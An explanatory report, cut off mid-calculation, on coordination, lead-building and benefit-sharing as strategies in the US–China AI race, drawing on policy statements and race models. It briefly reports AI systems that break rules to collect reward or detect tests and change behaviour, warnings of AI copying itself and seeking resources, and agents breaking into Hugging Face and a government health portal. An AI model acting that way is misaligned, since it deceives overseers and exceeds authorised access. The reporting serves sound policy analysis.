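# Coordination, lead-building and benefit-sharing as strategies for the US–China AI race

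## What are the three strategies, and what are they meant to prevent?

Researchers and policymakers have proposed three strategies for managing the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence (AI): coordination, lead-building and benefit-sharing. Coordination means that the rivals agree on limits, rules or channels of communication, from a hotline for AI incidents to a halt in development that each side can verify. Lead-building means widening one country's advantage, by advancing faster or by slowing the rival. Benefit-sharing means giving other countries computing power, technology, income or access to AI, so that losing the race would harm them less.

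All three strategies respond to the worry that the US and China, in their rush, will build dangerous AI or fight over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that joins such a race: its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the technology altogether.

### Basic terms

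Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for advanced AI in general. Nobody knows when either will arrive. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, estimated a 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many estimates have since moved earlier. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AI could take over the research that improves AI. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

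Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. All three strategies involve compute because it comes from physical hardware, which a government can withhold from a rival, cap under a treaty or give away.

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of the case for racing depends on the idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect such an advantage. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader improves faster than its rival, so even a small gap grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to develop missile defences that cancel a nuclear deterrent, cyberattacks that disable retaliation,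 and coordinated swarms of drones.

Critics have disputed several steps in that reasoning. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's argument, in which the researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still command only a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise in its productivity. He accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

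### What makes a competition a race

Competition over a technology becomes a race when countries stand to gain a lot from being ahead of their rivals, according to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford. They then have strong reasons to give up other things they value, such as safety, transparency and accountability, for a better chance of coming first.

An AI race is dangerous because developers who test a system for months before deploying it, or who assign researchers and compute to safety, advance more slowly than those who do neither. Governments face the same trade-off between caution and speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which every major power says it supports responsible AI while it delays or weakens concrete rules.

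The policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability conflict as sharply as Bostrom's model assumes. In a reply included in *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, he suggests that customers may reward careful firms, and that systems that work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. According to the summary, even a selfish competitor has a reason for some caution, since control over a ruined world is worth nothing. Grace extended this argument in TIME in 2023. In a classic arms race, one party could in theory get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", and rushing can then be the losing move. She argues that the right choice depends on factors such as how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. Policy can change some of these factors, and each of the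 three strategies tries to do so.

### Four outcomes to avoid

Four bad outcomes give a common measure for the strategies: loss of control, war between the powers, domination by one state, and forgone benefits.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways humans cannot correct. Giving AI the goals its makers intend is an unsolved technical problem called alignment. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly break rules to collect the reward, and to others that can often detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure reflects opinion, and a review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar the same year found it hard to be extremely confident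 either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the rivals to collaborate on it.

War could start deliberately, if one side attacked to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, or by accident, if automated systems left leaders too little time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles, so each side may misjudge its chances. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either side would attack deliberately, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might take the risk if it could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

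Each government has reason to fear domination by the other. Domination could also happen within a country. Dafoe warns that AI lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to leaders, and Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

Forgone benefits are the advances in medicine, energy, education and growth that the world misses if it stops or delays AI, or that a few countries keep for themselves. Instead of forgone benefits, Dafoe's list of catastrophic risks includes a slow erosion of values, in which each competitor keeps giving up what it cares about to stay in the contest. But a comparison of strategies has to include forgone benefits, because they are one of the drawbacks of caution. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, rejects AI disarmament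 for this reason.

### The causal claims

Coordination removes each side's reason to hurry. If each can see that the other has stopped at an agreed limit, neither falls behind by stopping there too, and both can use the time to work on safety. This depends on verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. The limit must also bind everyone who could build dangerous systems. Rendall and colleagues expect that group to grow in the long run, as better algorithms let more actors develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

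A lead gives the country in front time to work on safety. People usually measure a lead by how many months the other side would need to catch up, so a country six months ahead could in principle pause for five and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead by doing extra alignment work while AI is improving fastest. The argument fails if the leader uses that time to pull further ahead instead.

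Benefit-sharing is meant to make coming second less damaging. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes a cautious version of this argument, suggesting that a neutral coalition with its own powerful AI might soften the strategic consequences of falling behind. Bostrom gave a reason why a winner could share without losing much: people have diminishing returns to resources, so the second half of an enormous fortune adds much less than the first. He also noted that this may hold less well in future if resources can buy extra years of life, and not just more entertainment than people have time to enjoy.

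A winner could share AI's benefits in several ways. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit-sharing broadly as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The usual motives include growth in poorer countries. In a summary under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. Using any of these to restrain a rival great power is a narrower aim and harder to achieve, because income may make up for lost wealth but does little for a government that fears military defeat.

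### Reducing one danger and raising another

A wide lead may give the leading country time to prevent a loss of control over AI. It also brings that country closer to domination, which its rival can foresee. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. They say he also seemed to assume that the United States could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

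A verified halt has different drawbacks. The world gives up benefits from AI while the halt lasts, in return for more time. Dafoe observes that enforcement may also concentrate power, because keeping the world safe from misaligned AI could require centralised control over development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with a ready ability to shut them down. An authority with these powers would itself need safeguards against capture.

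Benefit-sharing spreads the gains from AI and makes domination less likely, but sharing some of those gains can narrow the lead. Dafoe reasons that if close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones, leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. This concern applies most to models and compute, which recipients can use directly to develop their own AI. Cash payments carry less of this risk.

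### Close relatives

Deterrence by threat also aims to hold a rival back, but it relies on fear of attack or sabotage, not the rival's consent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats "carefully crafted deterrence measures" as separate from cooperation and a possible addition to it. The distinction matters because a government that holds back under threat has promised nothing and would benefit from finding a way around the threat.

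From outside, a race to win outright can look much like lead-building, since both call for more chips, more researchers and perhaps tighter export controls (legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services abroad), but they differ in the purpose of the lead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project with the goal of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Lead-building as a safety strategy requires a margin over the rival and an intention to use it for safety. Lawfare illustrates the importance of the margin with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. Running may be sensible for someone who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at mile zero, but two runners who start side by side have far less reason to run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum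 add that the main reason for racing, to keep an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, is equally a reason to cooperate.

A unilateral halt requires no negotiation, but it leaves the other country free to continue and may hand it the lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the "unilateralist's curse" here, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

### Where the options come from

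Most of these ideas were already in Bostrom's book. In its fourteenth chapter, he describes a race dynamic in which every project sacrifices safety for a greater chance of winning, and he recommends collaboration as the remedy. He expected collaboration to increase safety, slow progress, reduce conflict, let safety ideas be exchanged more freely and make outcomes more equal, so his proposal combined coordination with sharing. He wanted collaboration to begin early, while nobody yet knew who would gain most from it. As a start, he proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

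Dafoe's agenda separated the three strategies. For coordination, he considers options ranging from informal norms to treaties to an international agency that would itself control the dangerous technology. On leads, he asks whether a smaller lead really makes a race more dangerous, and whether one side could form a winning coalition. On benefit-sharing, he suggests that governments might commit to redistributing future AI wealth now, while they are still uncertain who will hold it. Two years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) added the idea of sharing control, since parties that can all steer a single system have less need to race to build the first one.

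Later writers have divided the field according to the question they wanted to answer. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) identifies a dominant view in US politics, that the country should preserve a general technological advantage over China, and a rival view that superintelligence is dangerous enough to require cooperation that includes China. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider only coordination, comparing a non-proliferation regime, a verification-based regime, and an international monopoly on the technology. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty, and they conclude that it is too soon to say which of the three is most feasible.

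Convergence Analysis, a research group, distinguishes Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. The first and third are both forms of coordination, with development continuing under common rules in one and stopping in the other, while Strategic Advantage is lead-building. The ranking of the three depends on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. Long timelines favour cooperation, short timelines with manageable alignment favour building a lead, and very hard alignment favours a moratorium unless transformative AI is decades away. Switching from cooperation to lead-building is also easier than the reverse, because a country that has begun by racing will struggle to win back a partner.

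Benefit-sharing has no separate place in that scheme, perhaps because it so often appears as something offered to secure an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists it among the incentives for states to join a safety treaty. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

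Amadori and colleagues classify beliefs about AI, and their classification covers strategies only by implication. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower the rest, so they will see a lead as necessary to avoid ruin. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so for them a national lead is worth little unless it provides a way to keep control. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the order between states. For them the contest is largely about income and jobs, where sharing has most to offer. The doctrines do not correspond exactly to policies, however. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues cite for the dominance doctrine, wanted the United States to offer China noninterference and a share of the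 peaceful benefits in exchange for non-proliferation and safety rules, once it was clear that America would win.

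## Are the two countries racing, and what does each want?

A rival's goals affect whether it will accept limits, tolerate a lead or value a share of the gains. The US and China are competing over AI, but their governments may not both be racing to build AGI. American leaders openly describe a race, while until recently most evidence suggested that China's government was more interested in using AI throughout its economy. That contrast became less sharp during 2026.

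### The race as Washington describes it

In 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan-style programme to develop AGI, which remains the plainest American statement of a race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this as one of a growing number of calls for the government to help secure frontier AI research, and describes that research as badly exposed to Chinese espionage. Private companies, rather than a government programme, still build America's leading models.

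The Trump administration subtitled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) writes that the Biden administration, by contrast, saw AI as a race that a country could lead but might never win.

In 2025 the contest was largely commercial. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described it as one between two "AI stacks", meaning the chips, models and related services that each country supplies. According to Werbach, Krishnan wanted American models on American hardware to do as much of the world's AI processing as possible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, thought the Trump administration was more sceptical about AGI than the Biden administration, which had reportedly restricted chip exports partly to secure an AGI lead. Trump's decision in December 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's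 H200 chips to China fits that view. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision by arguing that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence being close. It also claimed that AI progress had reached a plateau, which has not held up.

In November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration uses that word broadly, so the remark is weak evidence about whether he has adopted AGI as a goal. It does show that he regards the United States as ahead and wants it to stay there.

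### What China is working towards

China's main AI policy, the AI Plus initiative, is about using AI, and China could meet its targets without building AGI. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the initiative in August 2025. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* ("Communists and AI", 2026), a Russian analysis, the targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

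Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. The last point is the weakest, because a government might well hide such a project.

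Some Chinese companies have been more ambitious for longer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal since 2023. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News treated this as a signal of a shift in China's approach (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*). By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), who collected these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

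*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but that limited compute and slower progress lead them to think any runaway acceleration is a long way off. This belief, which Chinese policymakers seem to share, would help explain why the companies are less alarmed than American ones. They are still trying to move faster, hoping to close the gap with American models. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI was the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution", and according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), he presented it as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

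There is good evidence that China is racing to catch up, but little evidence that its government is racing to build AGI. This difference may matter less as Chinese companies approach the frontier, because American planners who see a Chinese model improve cannot easily tell whether its developers want to use it in factories or to build AI that outperforms humans.

Critics of the race story think it may be causing the two countries to race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which American fear of a decisive Chinese advantage led to chip restrictions, which gave China reason to build its own chip industry and compete harder. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, a paper from Tsinghua University, adds that talk of a race encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows how much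 of China's effort the American measures caused. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the major US controls of October 2022.

### The race among American firms

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". The companies have invoked China when asking the government to build energy infrastructure, scrap state regulation and give them access to copyrighted data.

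If American AI firms are racing mainly against each other, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove only part of the pressure. The firms would still compete for customers, researchers and investors, and each would still worry that a month's delay for caution might let a rival take the lead. The US government would have to restrain its own companies as well as reassure them about China. But the argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Chan describes the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so American executives in 2026 have reason to worry about Chinese rivals too.

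### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and unreleased American ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the lag was four to seven months on cyber tasks. It may be different for other skills.

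Less formal judgements are similar. Mint reported in September that researchers at Chinese labs say their labs trail the American ones by months or more. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He expects this closeness to complicate any talks.

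The gap in compute looks wider. Epoch AI surveyed known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and found that about 75% of their computing performance was in the United States and about 15% in China. The survey covered only a small part of the world's AI compute, and both countries have built a great deal since.

A simplified calculation can convert a gap in hardware into a gap in months. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fivefold each year, and China has one-fifth as much compute as the United States. If both countries used the same methods and devoted the same share of their chips to their best models, China would reach each level of capability one year after the United States. A lag of four to seven months would mean that China is getting more out of its compute than this calculation suggests.

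A follower might keep up with the leader partly because it can learn from published research and avoid experiments that the leader has already shown to be useless. It can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). A company with fewer chips can also concentrate them on one or two models, while a richer competitor uses much of its compute to serve customers.

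Benchmarks also measure what one copy of a model can do, not how many copies a country has the compute to run. Two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how many automated programmers, analysts or cyber defenders they can run. If AI took over AI research, the number of automated researchers would differ in the same way, so an advantage in compute could widen today's small gap even if Chinese companies continued to match each American technique within months.

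### What the Chinese government wants

Chen puts Party control first among the dangers of AI. His article in the magazine *China Cybersecurity* lists six main risks, which Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026) summarises in Bulgarian from a Newsweek report. The first is that hostile forces will use AI models outside Chinese control to spread messages that threaten "political security". The others are attacks on critical infrastructure, the theft of sensitive data by foreign intelligence services, restrictions on technology exports, challenges to social control, and AI in warfare. As Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Chen does not mention human extinction.

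Beijing's domestic rules reflect the same priorities. According to Chan, companies must register most new public-facing models with the government and put them through a series of tests before release. Officials want to keep chatbots from saying things they consider wrong about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and they worry about a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) also describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

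Economic growth is the main reason for AI Plus. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect the policy to China's attempt to move away from low-cost exports. But rapid adoption threatens the stability that the Party values. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, warned that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years. According to Vedomosti, the stability of China's economy depends on what happens to those workers. The Chinese government might therefore welcome more time to adjust, though it could gain that time by slowing adoption at home without slowing research.

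China also fears depending on the United States. American chip restrictions have held Chinese labs back, and Xi has pushed for a self-sufficient AI industry in response. In July 2026 he called on countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", which Mint described as a veiled criticism of those restrictions. This fear limits what benefit-sharing can achieve, because access to American models or data centres would make China more dependent on the United States, which could withdraw that access in a crisis.

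Beijing also wants to influence how other countries use AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. At the BRICS summit, he proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform. Chinese open-weight models support this effort because foreign developers can adapt them without paying an American company.

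Research ties offer some evidence of how third countries are moving. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. They compared the number of collaborations and citations between countries with the number expected from each country's overall output. By this measure, the US and China have drawn apart since 2000, even though they have published more joint papers. The UK and Germany moved towards the US and away from China, while India, South Korea and Singapore moved the other way. France, Canada and Japan moved closer to both. In 2017–2021, the US had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17. Co-authorship is a poor measure of political loyalty, and the data end before the current chip controls, but the results suggest that some countries are open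 to China's offers.

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, at least on paper. The country's cyberspace regulator warned in September 2024 that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to jacquesthibs, who also notes that the journal did not call for slowing down.

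### What the US government wants

The United States has many of the same motives as China but starts ahead. Its security officials fear what Beijing could do with a lead in AI and that China will steal American work. Trump speaks of prosperity more often than of danger. At the Shenzhen summit, he called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution.

Washington competes for third countries mostly by selling them the American AI stack and warning them against China's. Vice President JD Vance told governments in February 2025 that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". NewsDrum's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI* reports the remark and Beijing's objection to drawing lines by ideology. Both governments therefore offer AI to the rest of the world partly to keep the other from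 supplying it. Their offers might spread AI's benefits more widely, but they give neither government a reason to race less.

The US is also vulnerable. China responded to US controls by restricting critical minerals and rare earths, and factories in Taiwan make the most advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to using those chips to reach AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

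Fear of uncontrolled systems grew in Washington during 2026, after nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal. Such incidents give both governments a reason to talk, since either could mistake a runaway American or Chinese agent for a deliberate attack. Former US officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn about the United States in the same way.

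### Why neither government will slow down first

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. In the same essay he argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the US should keep denying China its best chips and chipmaking equipment. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

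China rejected a slowdown that would have kept it in second place, so its answer does not prove that it would refuse one on equal terms. But there are other reasons to expect a refusal. Chan asks why China would slow down if its leaders do not believe a crisis is imminent, and equal terms would be hard to define. If both countries stopped where they were, the United States would keep its lead, and if China continued until it caught up, the United States would give up the advantage it considers its best protection.

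Trump objected for the opposite reason. On the day of Guo's statement, he called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Later that month he agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November he told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

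These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump mainly objects to international bodies and to rules that would slow American companies. Narrow arrangements between two leaders involve neither. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described such an approach on 10 November, saying that the two countries would compete while exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump may instead have no settled position, which would give Beijing less reason to rely on his promises.

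Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, made the most specific Chinese proposal for cooperation. Liu wants the two countries to begin with a shared vocabulary for AI risks. According to the Korean journalist 최's article *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, which is based on South China Morning Post reporting, Liu thinks they should decide together how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training because the risks have grown.

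Liu doubts that fixed red lines would work while the technology is changing so quickly, and prefers a system in which the response rises with the risk. It would have to survive even if competition intensified. Neither country would have to share model parameters or core technology, or adopt the other's industrial policy. Liu also wants closer supervision of leading companies, and expects American firms to disclose information about risks first because so many of their best models are closed.

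The last demand would give China information about its rival, and Washington will probably be suspicious of it. Liu's third question is more promising because it allows for circumstances in which both countries should stop training, which goes further than the Foreign Ministry did in September. But a think tank can suggest an idea without committing the government, and nothing so far shows that Xi has adopted this one.

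### What Washington can promise

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. From January they will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The journalist Shakeel Hashim has predicted that Congress will pass a bill regulating frontier models early in 2027, and that Trump might even sign it. But the president keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

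A domestic law would make American promises to China more credible. The White House can offer talks or change chip licences without Congress, but it has less power to make private laboratories stop training or open their records. Even the planned incident channel depends on such powers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A formal treaty would be harder still, since it needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A political agreement is easier to make because it doesn't need that vote, but the next president could also abandon it more easily.

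The midterm election gave Democrats no obvious mandate for a bargain with China. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) attributes the result partly to anger over prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Much of the discontent about AI concerned data centres, and voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on them. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

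The AI industry spent heavily on the election and gained little. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Most Republicans backed by AI-funded political committees lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry is also divided over regulation, with a committee tied to Anthropic supporting stricter rules and one funded partly by Andreessen and Brockman opposing them.

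American companies are also divided over chip controls on China. Developers of closed models stand to gain from controls that hold back cheaper Chinese competitors, while chipmakers lose sales in what Brookings calls the world's largest chip market. Some companies would therefore support an American offer to ease the controls in return for safety commitments, and others would oppose it. These interests give Beijing reason to wonder whether an American safety proposal is also a trade measure, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

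Local limits on data centres could weaken the American position without getting anything from China in return. They may slow the growth of compute in the United States, or developers may build elsewhere. Google, for example, has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If Chinese leaders expect American voters to slow American AI anyway, they will have less reason to offer concessions in exchange for an agreed limit.

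## What do models of races predict about leads, sharing and restraint?

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow down first, because each expects the other to press on. Game theorists study such problems with simplified models, in which a few numbers represent the size of the lead, how much a country gives up for safety, and how bad losing would be. Nobody can measure those numbers for the United States and China, so the models cannot forecast what either country will do. But researchers can change one number at a time to see whether a country would then have room to be more careful.

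### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

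A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is its enmity towards the winning team. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and explain that an enmity of 0.4 means regarding another team's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

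Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, which both papers write as Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D, which is then roughly its probability of success. If it lets the leader win, it receives (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently when s > D/e. A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore choose safety of at most D/e, or full safety once D reaches e.

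With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.5. Halving the enmity has the same effect, and doing both allows full safety. In this model, lead-building and benefit-sharing strengthen each other as long as lead-building doesn't increase enmity and benefit-sharing doesn't shrink the lead.

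But a policy that lengthens the lead could easily raise enmity too. For example, export controls might lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but also convince the rival that losing would be as bad as a disaster, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1. Safety would then stay at 0.25. In general, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if enmity grows by a smaller percentage than the lead does.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this calculation. If the United States leads, the limit on its caution depends on how Beijing would regard an American victory, and Washington's own fear of a Chinese victory does not change it.

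The model measures lead and safety on the same scale, where 1 is the head start a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If those precautions take 25 months, a five-month lead is 0.2. If researchers found a way to do the same safety work in ten months, the same lead would be 0.5, and with an enmity of 0.8 the leader could maintain a safety level of about 0.63 instead of 0.25. Faster safety work therefore has the same effect as a longer lead, without giving the rival a new reason for alarm. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

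Sharing works by reducing enmity. Bova and colleagues model this with a windfall clause, which lets the winner promise part of its prize to good causes. If the loser values the promised part as highly as a victory of its own, pledging half the prize halves its enmity. If the loser considers the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the same pledge reduces an enmity of 0.8 only to 0.5, and the leader in the example can maintain safety of 0.4. This assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is much harder with military superiority than with profit.

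### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average the danger over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random. They assume that everyone knows every team's capability, and that capabilities can differ by at most as much as a team would lose by taking full safety precautions. With two teams at maximum enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42%. With five teams at maximum enmity, it rises to 83%, so rivalry among each country's own companies adds to the danger.

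Their most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. If neither of the two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, the average risk falls from 67% to 50%. A leader that can see a rival close behind must cut safety to stay in front, whereas one that cannot see its rival chooses a level of safety for a typical race, in which the gap is often wider. The result assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once, which limits its force as an argument against inspections and other forms of transparency.

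### What it takes to stop cheating

The following calculation, which is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, extends their model to show how strong an agreement would have to be.

If both countries promise full safety and keep the promise, the leader wins safely and the follower receives 1 − e. If the follower secretly cuts its safety to just under 1 − D, it wins instead and can expect almost 1 − D. The follower therefore gains almost e − D by cheating, and an expected penalty of at least e − D would deter it. The expected penalty is the chance that inspectors catch the cheating, multiplied by what the follower would then lose.

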